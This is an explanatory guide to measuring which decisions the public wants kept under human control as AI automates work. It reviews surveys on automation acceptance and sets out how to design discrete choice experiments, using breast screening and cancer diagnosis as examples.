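# Measuring which tasks the public wants humans to keep as AI automates work

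## What it means to want a task kept in human hands

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does many kinds of work that once needed a person, but some people want certain decisions left to humans even where a machine would make them more accurately. Researchers can measure how strong that wish is, which tasks it covers and what people would give up for it. One of their main tools is the discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in who makes a decision, how accurate the decision is and what it costs.

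Breast screening is one example. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Across all the scans, the system found more cancers than the first human reader but also called back more women for further tests. On women's first screens, it found at least as many cancers and called back fewer women, 7.1% compared with the first human reader's 11.8%. Suppose a woman about to attend her first screening hears these figures and says she still wants a human to read her scan.

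Someone who wants a task kept in human hands could mean several things. Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, held online discussions with forty Australian women about ways to bring AI into screening. Some participants took human control to mean that a radiologist looks at every scan. Others thought a machine could clear the lowest-risk scans, as long as radiologists spent their time on the difficult ones. Participants also wanted someone who would be accountable for the decision and could explain it to them, and they worried about radiologists' jobs and skills.

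A patient may also want a human involved only to reduce mistakes, without objecting to the use of AI. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a hypothetical AI tool that detects 95% of the nodules on a lung scan where radiologists detect 90%. A radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the tool missed, because the two miss different nodules.

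These wishes call for different arrangements. A hospital could have software read every scan and make a named doctor responsible for every result. That would provide some accountability, but the woman who wants a person to look at her scan still wouldn't get what she wants.

### The four degrees of human control

Researchers need a fixed vocabulary for who decides. Four degrees of human control cover most cases, here with a screening scan as the example:

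1. A human decides alone. A radiologist reads the scan without any AI.
2. A human decides with AI advice. The software marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back.
3. An AI decides and a human can intervene. The software's verdict stands unless a radiologist overrules it.
4. An AI decides alone. No radiologist sees the scan.

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) presented four options much like these to a sample of the Swiss population. People who work on AI oversight often call the second degree "human-in-the-loop" and the third "human-on-the-loop".

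The third is the hardest to word. Baumann and colleagues describe it in their introduction as an AI decision with possible human intervention, but in the answer option their respondents read, a human should always check the decision. A radiologist who must check every scan has a different job from one who may step in, and a respondent might accept the first arrangement but reject the second.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-level Human Agency Scale, which runs from an AI that handles a task on its own to one that cannot function without continuous human involvement. The levels describe how much human help a task needs to be done well. They don't show who has final authority over the result, since a person can be essential to a task without having that authority.

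The degrees apply to single decisions, and a workflow can mix them. Under one plan that the Australian women discussed, software sorts the scans first and radiologists see only those above a risk threshold, so an AI alone decides for some women and humans decide for the rest. Someone asked about "AI in breast screening" can't know which group she would be in.

A human can also be involved in name only. Meaningful human control is control by a person who understands the system, can intervene in time and can be held responsible for the outcome. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if a tool is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts its result 99 times in a hundred, someone should talk to that radiologist. The radiologist officially makes the decision with AI advice, but has probably stopped checking some of the scans, a habit known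 as automation bias. Most people who ask for a human presumably want meaningful control, and most legal rules that demand human oversight are presumably intended to secure it, but a survey that mentions only "a human" doesn't tell respondents which kind of involvement it means.

### What people are objecting to

People may feel quite differently about the various tasks that make up an occupation. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa's 2025 article in Works in Progress, cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. Someone who says that AI should not replace radiologists may be thinking of the conversation about a bad result, and might not mind AI reading the images. Shao and colleagues asked about individual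 tasks because the tasks within one profession vary so much.

Showing that an AI does a task better removes a performance objection to its use, but not a principled one. Someone who distrusts software with data entry because it makes typing errors has a performance objection. Someone who thinks a machine has no business acting as a priest has a principled objection, and would still object if its sermons improved. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard University that is built on this distinction.

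Both kinds came up in the Australian discussions. The women rejected AI reading scans alone, but some said it might become acceptable in ten or twenty years and others said it never would. "Never" indicates a principled objection. Some of these women pointed to lost jobs and lost skills, which more accurate software would not bring back, so a principled objection need not rest on the view that machine decisions are wrong in themselves. "Not yet" is ambiguous, because a woman who says it may be waiting for better software or may only want time to get used to the idea.

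The last distinction is between a personal choice, which is wanting a human for oneself, and a rule for everyone, which requires a human to decide in every case, whatever the individual patient prefers. Some of the Australian women suggested that a patient should be able to opt out of AI in her own care, a personal choice that would leave other women free to accept AI. The NHS screening programme has a rule for everyone because, as Kelly and colleagues note, it requires human readers for both readings of every mammogram.

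People can want a human to do a task for them without wanting the same for everyone, and the reverse is also possible. A woman may want a radiologist to read her own scan but not mind if a neighbour chooses a machine to get her result sooner. Another may be content with a machine for her own scan but still want the screening programme to keep human readers, because she thinks the country would regret losing their skills. Letting patients opt out of machine reading would satisfy the first woman, but it would do very little to preserve the skills the second is worried about.

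### Why an ordinary poll cannot tell these apart

Pollsters usually ask people whether they approve of AI doing a task. Baumann and colleagues, for example, asked how acceptable respondents would find it if an AI system made a given decision, with five answers from "not acceptable at all" to "definitely acceptable". Four people could choose the lowest answer for medical diagnosis and mean different things by it. One thinks current software makes too many mistakes, another would object even if it made none, a third wants a human doctor for herself but doesn't mind what other patients do, and a fourth wants the health service to ban AI diagnosis.

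The pollster also cannot know how good an AI each respondent was imagining. Baumann and colleagues narrowed this down by telling respondents to consider today's systems and their obvious further developments, but not machines that surpass human intelligence. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it doesn't show what the same people would want if the software became much better than a doctor.

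Careful pollsters can fix some of this. Baumann and colleagues added a question on which of the four degrees would be best for each decision. Friis and Riley had people rate occupations twice, first with AI as it stands and then with an AI that does the job better than humans and at lower cost. A respondent who changes from no to yes was objecting, at least in large part, to AI's performance. But respondents still give up nothing whichever answer they choose, so a person with a faint preference for a human doctor and a person who would wait a month to see one can both say no.

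In practice, human control often has drawbacks. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), the same Google system replaced one of the two usual readers, and pairs of human readers settled the disputed scans. The pairs removed many of the system's false alarms. They also overruled it on 93 women it had rightly flagged, whose cancers were found at that screening or in the following 39 months. Wanting humans to have the final say means accepting both effects, but survey respondents who are asked only whether they approve aren't told about either.

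### What a discrete choice experiment does instead

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe every option by the same features, called attributes, and vary their values, called levels. "Who decides" can be an attribute, with the four degrees of human control as its levels. Respondents pick one option from a pair, then do the same for more pairs with different levels. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked each person ten such questions. The method comes from econometrics and marketing science, according to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), and rests on random utility theory, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed. The theory assumes that people choose the option worth the most to them, where an option's worth is the total worth of its attributes plus a part that the researcher cannot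 see. A statistical model, commonly a logit model, uses many choices to estimate the weight of each level. Political scientists and marketers use closely related designs called conjoint experiments, usually with randomly drawn features.

A question about breast screening might read:

*Imagine that a national programme offers you a free mammogram, and that you can choose who reads it. Which of these two options would you take?*

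| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to call you back for tests | Radiologists alone | An AI alone |
| Cancers missed | 9 in every 10,000 women screened | 6 in every 10,000 women screened |
| Healthy women called back | 440 in every 10,000 | 440 in every 10,000 |
| Wait for your result | 2 weeks | 2 days |

The figures for option A are close to those Pearce and colleagues gave their respondents about existing Australian screening, but the figures for the AI are invented. Both options have the same false alarm rate, so a woman who picks A accepts three more missed cancers per 10,000 women and twelve more days of waiting to have a human make the decision. Later questions might cut the AI's missed cancers to two, or give the radiologists AI advice, and the researchers would look for when she changes her choice. To study a rule for everyone, they would change the opening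 lines and ask which option the programme should use for all women.

Some respondents, called refusers, choose the human option whatever the alternative offers within the range shown. This could reflect an objection in principle or a concern about performance. For example, a woman concerned about performance might have switched if the survey had offered a rate of one missed cancer in 10,000, or she might not believe the figures it showed her.

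For everyone else, the choices show willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up, in money, time or accuracy, to get a feature. *Nepalese Cancer Patients' Willingness to Pay for Improved Quality of Life* used a fee. Pearce and colleagues used days of waiting, because Australian women pay nothing for screening. Willingness to pay is the weight of the feature divided by the weight of one unit of what is given up. If a human decision carries eight times the weight of one day's wait, people would on average wait eight days longer to get it.

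### Survey answers and real choices

All of these answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose. A revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has consequences for them, as when a clinic offers both kinds of reading and a woman has to pick one before her scan. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people choose in a survey without consequences and what they choose when the same decision is real. For example, twelve days of worry are easier to accept on a questionnaire than in real life.

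Respondents may also have reasons to answer untruthfully. A question is incentive compatible if answering it truthfully is the respondent's best strategy. The sample question could fail this test, because a woman who would be happy with the faster AI result might still choose option A in the hope that the health service will see the totals and hire more radiologists. This makes sense only if she believes that the survey answers may affect a decision she cares about, a belief researchers call consequentiality. They generally want respondents to hold this belief, because someone who expects the survey to have no effect has little reason to weigh nine missed cancers against six.

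## Choosing which tasks to ask about

A researcher who wants to know which decisions people would keep for humans across a whole economy has thousands to choose from. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, has 1,016 occupation titles, and most of them cover many separate tasks. A choice experiment can cover only a handful of tasks. If 1,000 people answer ten questions each about five tasks, the researcher gets 2,000 choices per task, which is probably enough to estimate how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. The same 10,000 choices spread over a thousand tasks would leave ten per task, too few for a useful estimate.

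A cheaper survey can first narrow the list of tasks. Many people quickly rate many tasks, and the researcher uses only the most informative ones in the choice experiment. Several surveys of this kind already exist, though they differ in who responded and in how capable an AI the respondents had in mind.

### The Harvard survey of occupations

Friis and Riley, the Harvard researchers who separated performance objections from principled ones, ran the broadest survey, asking 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Each person read the titles and standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations and rated each one, giving 23,570 ratings in all. They said whether AI should assist workers with the occupation's core tasks and whether it should take those tasks over completely, first for current AI and then for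 an imagined AI that was better and cheaper than humans.

A majority supported automating 30.0% of the occupations with current AI (95% confidence interval 27.1% to 33.0%) and 58.3% with the imagined AI, which was better and cheaper (55.1% to 61.5%). So at least 28% of the occupations had majority support only with the imagined AI. A choice experiment can show which improvement changed people's minds because it varies accuracy and cost separately, whereas this survey changed both at once.

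Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in an occupation is wrong in itself, however well it performs. People rated their agreement with seven statements, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Averaging the answers gives a score from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The researchers called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average score lay above 4, morally permissible if the whole interval lay below 4, and ambivalent if the interval included 4.

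People considered about 12% of occupations off limits to AI. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs* gives scores of 5.91 for clergy and 5.86 for childcare workers, against 2.31 for search marketing strategists. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Shanghai university's repost of a Harvard Business School article, also places therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists in the protected group. Search Engine Journal can't be right that "another 42%" of occupations left people ambivalent, because the 42% is what remains after the 58% with majority support, so it must include at least some of the protected 12%.

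The overall percentages are more reliable than the position of any one occupation. Each occupation received about 25 ratings, so its percentage can easily be off by 20 points in either direction. Having so few ratings also widens the confidence intervals, which pushes occupations into the ambivalent group. An ambivalent score could mean that people were indifferent, that they disagreed strongly, or that too few answered.

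### Doctors, judges and soldiers

Doctors, judges and soldiers feature in most arguments about human control, but the Harvard results don't clearly put any of them in the protected group. SUFE lists sports medicine physicians among the ambivalent occupations, along with bakers and nuclear reactor operators, but sports medicine is an unusual specialty from which to generalise about doctors. Neither SUFE nor Harvard Business School AI Institute mentions judges or soldiers. The Labor Department's database has no detailed data on occupations that exist only in the military, so researchers who build their task list from it have to add soldiers' tasks themselves.

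Job titles are too coarse here, as they were for radiologists. Downes and her colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their use of AI, and found that they would use it for some tasks in their job but not others. One academic would let AI suggest the key points for a lecture but not write it, because then the lecture wouldn't be her own contribution.

Surveys about specific uses of AI come closer to what a choice experiment needs. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 US adults about a set of 100 uses. Each person saw twelve, marked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The table shows some of the results.

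| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on bomb or missile launches | 1.34 | 97% | 64% | 64% |
| Setting criminal sentences, no human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |
| Robot surgery, no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 63% | 49% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 46% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
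| Triage in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 38% | 46% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 14% | 29% |

Ratings for doctors' tasks vary widely, from surgery near the bottom to triage near the middle. But the surgery item specifies that no doctor is present, while the triage item doesn't specify who has the final say, so some of the gap may come from how much human control people pictured. The same problem affects any comparison between sentencing "without human review" and a task with no such phrase. Eriksson and colleagues also didn't ask people to imagine an AI that outperforms judges or surgeons, so a low rating doesn't show that people object in principle. Military surveys have a similar pattern. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), support was lowest for fully autonomous lethal uses.

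### What makes a use of AI acceptable

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the five qualities could predict which uses people accept. They predicted each use's average acceptability rating from the share of people who ticked each quality for that use, with a model fitted to the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average ratings across uses, compared with 69.6% when the model included only risk and benefit.

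The first figure is probably too high. The same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked "risky" to match. To check for this, the researchers averaged the views of people who accepted each use and people who rejected it, giving the two groups equal weight. The five qualities then accounted for 46.6% of the variance, which is still a lot and is the safer figure to plan with.

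Among the forty uses by organisations, unnaturalness and dishonesty were associated with the largest drops in acceptability. A use that everyone called unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than one that nobody did, if the other qualities were equal. The difference was about 1.6 points for risk and about 1.0 for reduced accountability. More accurate software might remove the risk, but it wouldn't obviously make a machine judge seem more natural or give a defendant someone to hold responsible.

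These profiles help in choosing tasks. Almost everyone called robot surgery risky, so people might object less if the robot proved safer than a surgeon. Fewer people called AI judges in small claims courts risky, but two thirds thought they would reduce accountability, and people could still object to that however accurate the judges became. A choice experiment that included both tasks could test whether greater accuracy increases acceptance more for robot surgery than for AI judges.

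Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (not) use AI?*, surveyed a smaller sample of 197 people but asked them to explain their answers. Half judged AI tools for personal health and half judged AI that would do a worker's job. On average, 84% said a given health tool should be developed, compared with 59% for a given job replacement. Only 38% wanted an AI elementary school teacher, while 83% wanted AI for IT support. People who rejected a use were more likely to appeal to a rule, for example that the use is inherently wrong, than to weigh harms and benefits. Some people would allow others a service that they don't want themselves: 63% thought an AI telemarketer should be developed, but only 46% would use one. A screen with only one of these questions would miss the difference between a personal choice and a rule for everyone.

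### Why workers and the public answer different questions

The Stanford survey by Shao and colleagues asked workers about tasks in their own occupations. The researchers started with tasks in the Labor Department's database that people do on a computer at least once a month, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. They then kept only occupations with at least ten respondents, which left 1,500 workers, 844 tasks and 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they knew. Before answering, they talked about their work in a short recorded interview and considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their job.

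Respondents then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do it completely. The average was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Few tasks averaged near either end of the scale, with 7.1% at 4 or more and 6.2% at 2 or less. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above the midpoint.

A second question was how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete each task effectively. Workers answered on the five-level Human Agency Scale, on which higher levels mean more human involvement. Level 3, an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose level 5. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level than a panel of AI experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers the levels they desire, but a worker could choose level 5 because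 AI does the task badly and still want it to improve.

In one task from the database, credit analysts study financial statements to judge how risky a loan would be. An analyst might find this tedious and gladly hand it over, while a loan applicant might want a human to hear why she missed three payments last year. The analyst is thinking about her working day, and the applicant about how the bank will treat her. Workers know the task better, but they also have a stake in it. In the Stanford data, they wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed and of tasks where they feared losing their jobs, although both correlations were weak. Shao and colleagues add that some workers may have held back honest answers because they worried about job security or surveillance.

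Surveys of the public have a different limitation. Friis and Riley didn't ask people about their own occupations, and Riley expects some respondents to become less comfortable once automation starts and more is at stake. The same person can also answer differently as a worker and as a member of the public. In *What is Work For?* (2026), British and American workers viewed AI as worse for society than for themselves.

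A study of demand for human decisions should therefore give the screen to the people those decisions affect, such as patients for diagnosis or the general public for sentencing. Workers can still help earlier by identifying which parts of a job are separate decisions and checking that each is described accurately.

A researcher could also ask an AI language model for the ratings. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks. A model's ratings agreed reasonably well with the workers', so the researchers used it to rate 10,131 tasks. A model could help shorten a very long list, but it can't replace the screen, because its agreement with one group of people at one time is poor evidence of what other people think a year later.

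### How quickly the answers go out of date

Opinion can change a lot in a short time. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it launched. Both surveys covered the same seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job candidates to interview, stopping a therapy and releasing prisoners.

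Averaged over the seven tasks, the share who wanted only a human to decide rose from 18% to 26%. The share who chose an AI decision with human oversight fell from 30% to 26%, and support for a human decision with AI advice barely changed, from 42% to 41%. These results don't prove that ChatGPT caused the shift, since many other things happened in those 17 months. The instruction to think of today's AI also referred to different technology in 2023.

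The broad ranking of the decisions changed less than the totals. In both years, people most wanted human control over prisoner release, stopping a therapy, hiring and diagnosis, and by 2023 about 40% wanted only humans to make these decisions. An old survey may therefore still help identify strong candidates to ask about, but it's a poor guide to how many people now object.

There doesn't appear to be a third Swiss survey, and other evidence of change is limited. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) compares nine measures of attitudes to AI from Pew Research Center's American surveys between 2021 and 2024. Only two measures appear in three surveys, and the other seven in two.

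The closest recent study, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. It covered 45 uses of AI agents, which are systems that can carry out whole tasks for someone. Each person judged nine uses, one from each area of life. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than tasks in mental health, physical health and professional work.

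The sample excluded anyone who had never used AI, and some respondents came from the researchers' own networks, so the results can't show whether the Swiss trend continued. Wheeler and colleagues also asked how people wanted the AI to do each task. They conclude that people often want to keep oversight or final authority, but people explicitly asked for review, approval or the last word in only 8.8% of the usable answers. People who wanted no AI never saw that question, so the answers exclude those most likely to become refusers in a choice experiment.

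Demand for human control can rise by nearly half in a year and a half, so a researcher should repeat the screen shortly before the choice experiment. Demand can also change after the experiment, over the longer period in which a legislator relies on the results.

### A procedure for choosing tasks

None of these surveys is a ready-made screen for a choice experiment. The following procedure combines their most useful parts.

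1. Make a list of around 100 decisions. Take candidates from the occupation database and the published surveys, then add what the database lacks, such as military decisions and the new work of supervising AI systems. Leave out chores that affect nobody except the worker.

2. Describe each one as a single decision about a particular person, in similar words and at similar length. "Deciding whether to call a woman back after a mammogram" is better than "radiology". Keep phrases such as "without human review" out of the descriptions, and ask about the degree of control separately.

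3. Recruit about 1,000 people from the population that the decisions affect and give each of them ten decisions at random. That yields about 100 ratings per decision and a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, about half that of the Harvard survey's individual occupations.

4. For each decision, ask whether an AI should make it today, and whether it should if it made fewer mistakes than humans at the same cost. Then ask which of the four degrees of human control would be best, first for the respondent's own case and then for everyone. People who object should also say what would change their minds, as they did for Mun and colleagues.

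5. Sort the decisions by how the answers change. Some will have majority support already, some will gain it when the AI improves, and some will stay unpopular. Look at the spread as well as the average, because a decision that 60% would automate may still have a large minority who never would.

6. Choose five or six. Two should be decisions on which many people changed their answer, since those people are likely to trade accuracy against human control. Another two should be decisions that stayed unpopular, preferably for different reasons, such as accountability in one case and unnaturalness in the other. If possible, favour decisions that AI can already make well. Friis and Riley found occupations, including school psychologists and fraud examiners, in which capable AI meets moral resistance, and there the results would be of immediate use.

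7. Add one or two decisions that people are glad to automate, such as whether a clerk or a program enters their details into a form. If respondents give up as much accuracy for a human there as they do in a criminal trial, the experiment is probably picking up a general dislike of the word "AI", or a habit of ticking the human option.

8. If more than a few months pass before the main survey, put the chosen decisions to a fresh sample. Keep the wording identical, so that any change in the answers comes from the public and not from the questionnaire.

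## Writing the choice questions

After choosing five or six decisions, the researcher writes a set of choice questions for each. A badly written question can make a worry about accuracy look like an objection in principle, or make something people care about look trivial. The first decision might be a cancer diagnosis, in which a patient has had a lump scanned and the hospital has to tell him whether it is cancer.

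### Finding the attributes

Researchers usually choose attributes by reading earlier studies and then interviewing people like those who will take the survey. Szinay, Cameron and colleagues (2021) explain the steps in *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, using their own experiment on apps that help people stop smoking. Their review and interviews produced 14 attributes that influence whether people take up such an app. They kept five that had seemed important in the interviews and were easy to show in a survey: the price, the developer, the star rating, the description and the images. They recommend fewer than ten attributes, and five to seven is usual, because respondents struggle to compare options that differ in too many ways.

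An interviewer could ask people whether they would want a doctor to make the cancer diagnosis, and why. Someone might say that doctors make fewer mistakes, that she could sue the hospital, or that she could ask another doctor to look again. Those answers suggest three attributes: the error rate, who is liable, and whether the patient can appeal. Adding who makes the diagnosis, the wait and the cost gives six attributes.

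Each reason people give for preferring a human, such as accuracy, needs to be a separate attribute in the question, because respondents will otherwise read it into the word "human". If a question states only who decides and the price, a woman who believes that doctors are more accurate than AI will pick the doctor for that reason, but her choice will look like a principled objection to AI. To find out how often this happens, the researcher can give a random half of a test sample a version that leaves out the error rate. If respondents favor the human option much more strongly in that version, they were inferring that humans are more accurate.

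Stating the error rate doesn't fully solve the problem, since some respondents won't believe it. The researcher can ask respondents at the end which option they thought would make fewer mistakes, but this helps only if the researcher analyses the answers. *How are debriefing questions used in health discrete choice experiments?* (Pearce) surveyed researchers and found that on average they analysed only 37% of the follow-up questions they had asked.

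Each extra attribute also changes what the experiment measures. When a question states the error rate, the liability and the right of appeal, the weight people still give to "a doctor decides" reflects their wish for a human decision as such. When the question omits these attributes, the weight is larger because it also includes everything people assume about doctors. A hospital manager predicting how many patients would accept an AI service may need the larger weight. A legislator deciding whether to require a human probably needs the smaller one, because the law could secure accuracy, compensation and appeals in other ways.

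### Choosing the levels

The attributes for the cancer diagnosis could have the following levels. An introduction would tell respondents that every option gives the same number of false alarms, so "errors" means only missed cancers.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Who decides | A doctor studies the scan and decides without AI; a doctor studies the scan, sees an AI's opinion and decides; an AI decides, and a doctor can overrule it before you get the result; an AI decides and no doctor sees the scan |
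| Cancers missed, per 1,000 patients scanned | 10; 20; 40; 80 |
| Wait for the result | 1 day; 1 week; 2 weeks; 4 weeks |
| Cost to you | $0; $50; $100; $200 |
| Who must pay compensation for a missed cancer | The hospital; a public fund; nobody |
| Appeal | You can ask another doctor to decide again; you cannot |

The levels of "who decides" describe what the doctor does, because "a human is involved" could mean that a doctor makes the decision or only signs it. *Patients' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Applications Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis* (2021) reports an experiment with 428 people in China that included the level "AI diagnosis + clinicians' confirmation". This level scored 58 on the experiment's preference scale, compared with −12 for a clinician alone and −46 for an AI alone. A clinician could confirm a diagnosis by examining the patient again or by glancing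 at the screen, and the score doesn't show which of these respondents wanted. Splitting the level in two would have shown whether they much preferred a new examination to a glance at the screen, which would suggest a demand for meaningful human control that the original wording couldn't detect.

The same experiment shows how the range of an attribute affects its apparent importance. Accuracy ran from 60% to 100%, but diagnosis time ran only from 0 to 30 minutes. Importance is commonly calculated by dividing the gap between the scores of an attribute's best and worst levels by the sum of the gaps for all the attributes. By this measure, accuracy accounted for 39% of the total and diagnosis time for about 2%. Patients could care about time and still produce this result, since few people would accept a much less accurate diagnosis to save half an hour. If accuracy had run only from 90% to 100%,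 and the scores for each level had stayed the same, it would have accounted for 14% and dropped from first place to fourth, behind the cost, the method of diagnosis and the time in the waiting room.

A narrow range can also make people with performance objections answer like refusers, so the error rates in the cancer example run from 10 to 80. But the range shouldn't be so wide that respondents stop believing it. Szinay and colleagues surveyed 34 people to choose the levels for price and star ratings, because a difference between 4.7 and 4.8 stars would have been too small to matter. They also warn that an attribute with more levels than the others tends to look more important, which is why the three numerical attributes in the cancer example have four levels each.

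Researchers should report how many extra missed cancers respondents would accept to keep a human doing the task, because this number depends less on the range of values used in the questions than a ranking of attributes does.

Some combinations of levels make no sense. *Patient preferences regarding treatment options for Waldenström's macroglobulinemia*, an experiment on a rare blood cancer, combined how, how often and where patients received a drug into a single attribute so that no option offered intravenous treatment at home. For the cancer diagnosis, "the doctor is personally liable" would make no sense with an AI that no doctor supervises, so the liability levels include only bodies that could pay under all four degrees of human control.

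The appeal attribute needs care too, because another doctor hears the appeal. A patient with a right of appeal can therefore still have a human review the AI's decision, but only by asking after getting the result. When a doctor can overrule the AI, the doctor steps in before the patient gets the result, and the patient may never know. Respondents need to understand this difference, and some who reject an AI deciding alone may accept it if they can appeal.

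### Choosing what people give up

The cancer example puts a price on a diagnosis, as people who pay for their own medical care will be used to. The same price may offend someone who believes care should be free, and a price on a fair trial would offend many more people. An offended respondent may ignore the price, always choose the cheapest option in protest, or abandon the survey. Researchers can look for these reactions by asking a few people to think aloud as they answer, and by checking whether a large group of respondents makes the same choices whatever the price.

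Waiting time is one alternative, and it suits health systems where patients pay nothing. But a four-week wait for a cancer diagnosis is also dangerous, so people who refuse to wait may be protecting their health. Researchers could tell respondents in the introduction that the wait won't affect treatment, if that would be believable.

Errors are often the best thing to ask people to trade for human involvement, since the usual argument is about whether to keep humans where machines make fewer mistakes. "How many more missed cancers would you accept to have a doctor decide?" is close to the question a legislator faces. Some people will find that trade offensive too, but legislators who require human decisions in such cases make the same trade, even if nobody mentions it.

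A tax suits questions about a rule for everyone, because the public would share the cost of the extra doctors or judges, while a fee suits questions about a personal choice. However, some people may reject an option only because they dislike taxes, and the researcher could mistake this for indifference to human control. Whatever the form of payment, respondents also need a reason to answer as if they would really have to pay.

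### Pairing the options

The six attributes in the cancer example make 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,536 possible options, and more than a million possible pairs. A full design, which uses every combination, works for very small experiments, such as one with three attributes of two levels each, which has eight options and 28 pairs. Larger experiments use a selection of the combinations. Szinay and colleagues had 432 possible options and used 96 of them in 48 pairs, which they divided into four sets of 12 so that each person answered only one set.

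In an orthogonal design, each level appears equally often and the attributes vary independently. Doctors and AIs therefore have low error rates equally often, which lets the researcher tell whether people are choosing doctors or accuracy. An orthogonal design doesn't require the researcher to guess the results in advance, but it can waste questions on pairs with an obvious answer.

A D-efficient design is meant to get more information from each question. The researcher gives a computer program a guess at the weight of each attribute, and the program selects the set of pairs that should give the most precise estimates if the guess is right. *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs*, a survey of the French public, followed the usual procedure of starting with guesses of zero in a small trial survey, then using the results as the guesses for the main one.

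D-efficient designs can perform badly when the guesses behind them are wrong. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *D-efficient or deficient?*, simulated choices between two journeys that differed in time and cost. They built D-efficient designs on the guess that people would pay $20 to save an hour of travel, then varied the true figure from $0 to $100. The standard D-efficient design was the best of those tested when the true figure was between $10 and $30, but the worst when it was below $5 or above $40. Across the whole range, drawing pairs at random worked about as well as any other method, especially after removing pairs in which one journey was better on both time and cost. Designs whose guesses were improved with a small first survey were still less robust than those that needed no guess.

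Guesses about how much people value human control are likely to be poor, since few people have measured it and the Swiss surveys found that opinion can change a lot in a year and a half. A random or orthogonal design is therefore safer for a first experiment, and a D-efficient one makes sense for repeating it. If the researcher guesses that accuracy matters most, the program may also leave out a choice between a doctor who misses 80 cancers and an AI that misses 10, because it treats the answer as predictable. That question is the most likely to reveal the refusers, so every respondent should get at least one like it.

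A pair can be removed for having an obvious answer only if both options have the same decider, or at least the same degree of human control. An AI that is cheaper, faster and more accurate than a doctor doesn't count as an obvious answer, because the experiment is meant to find out whether people consider it the better option. One pair with an obvious answer is worth keeping as a test of attention. *Medical Brain Drain*, a survey of Italian medical students, excluded five who had chosen a job offer that was strictly worse than the other. In the cancer example, a refuser who reads carefully would pass such a test, and someone clicking at random would often fail it.

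### Offering "neither" or present practice

Real patients can often turn down every option, so many experiments include a "neither" option. Szinay and colleagues included one because people can choose not to download any app. But a respondent who chooses "neither" doesn't reveal which of the two options he prefers, or why. A follow-up question can ask him to choose between them anyway.

For a question about cancer diagnosis, present practice, with its own error rate, wait and cost, is a better third option than "neither", which would leave the patient without a result. Present practice will usually involve a doctor, so people might choose it because it is familiar, because they trust it or because they want a human. The researcher can partly separate these motives by asking each time which of the two new options the respondent prefers, and then whether he would take it over present practice.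 Some of the new options should also have a doctor deciding alone, because a person who rejects even those in favour of present practice probably dislikes change, whoever decides.

### Using the same attributes for courts and war

A researcher who wants to compare medicine with law and war needs attributes that work in all three. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* is a useful model. It asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems described by ethical principles, such as privacy and fairness. It randomly assigned each person one setting, either medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and used the same 11 principles in all three. Each person answered 11 questions, choosing each time between two systems described by four principles each. To keep respondents thinking about their setting, the study showed them a picture of it throughout,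 had them write about how they would feel there, and included a reminder with every question.

Using the same list for every setting made differences between settings visible. Avoiding harm had about twice its average weight in medicine but only about a third of that average for loans, where fairness had the most weight. But the experiment had no attribute for accuracy or price, so it can't show how many errors people would accept in exchange for any principle.

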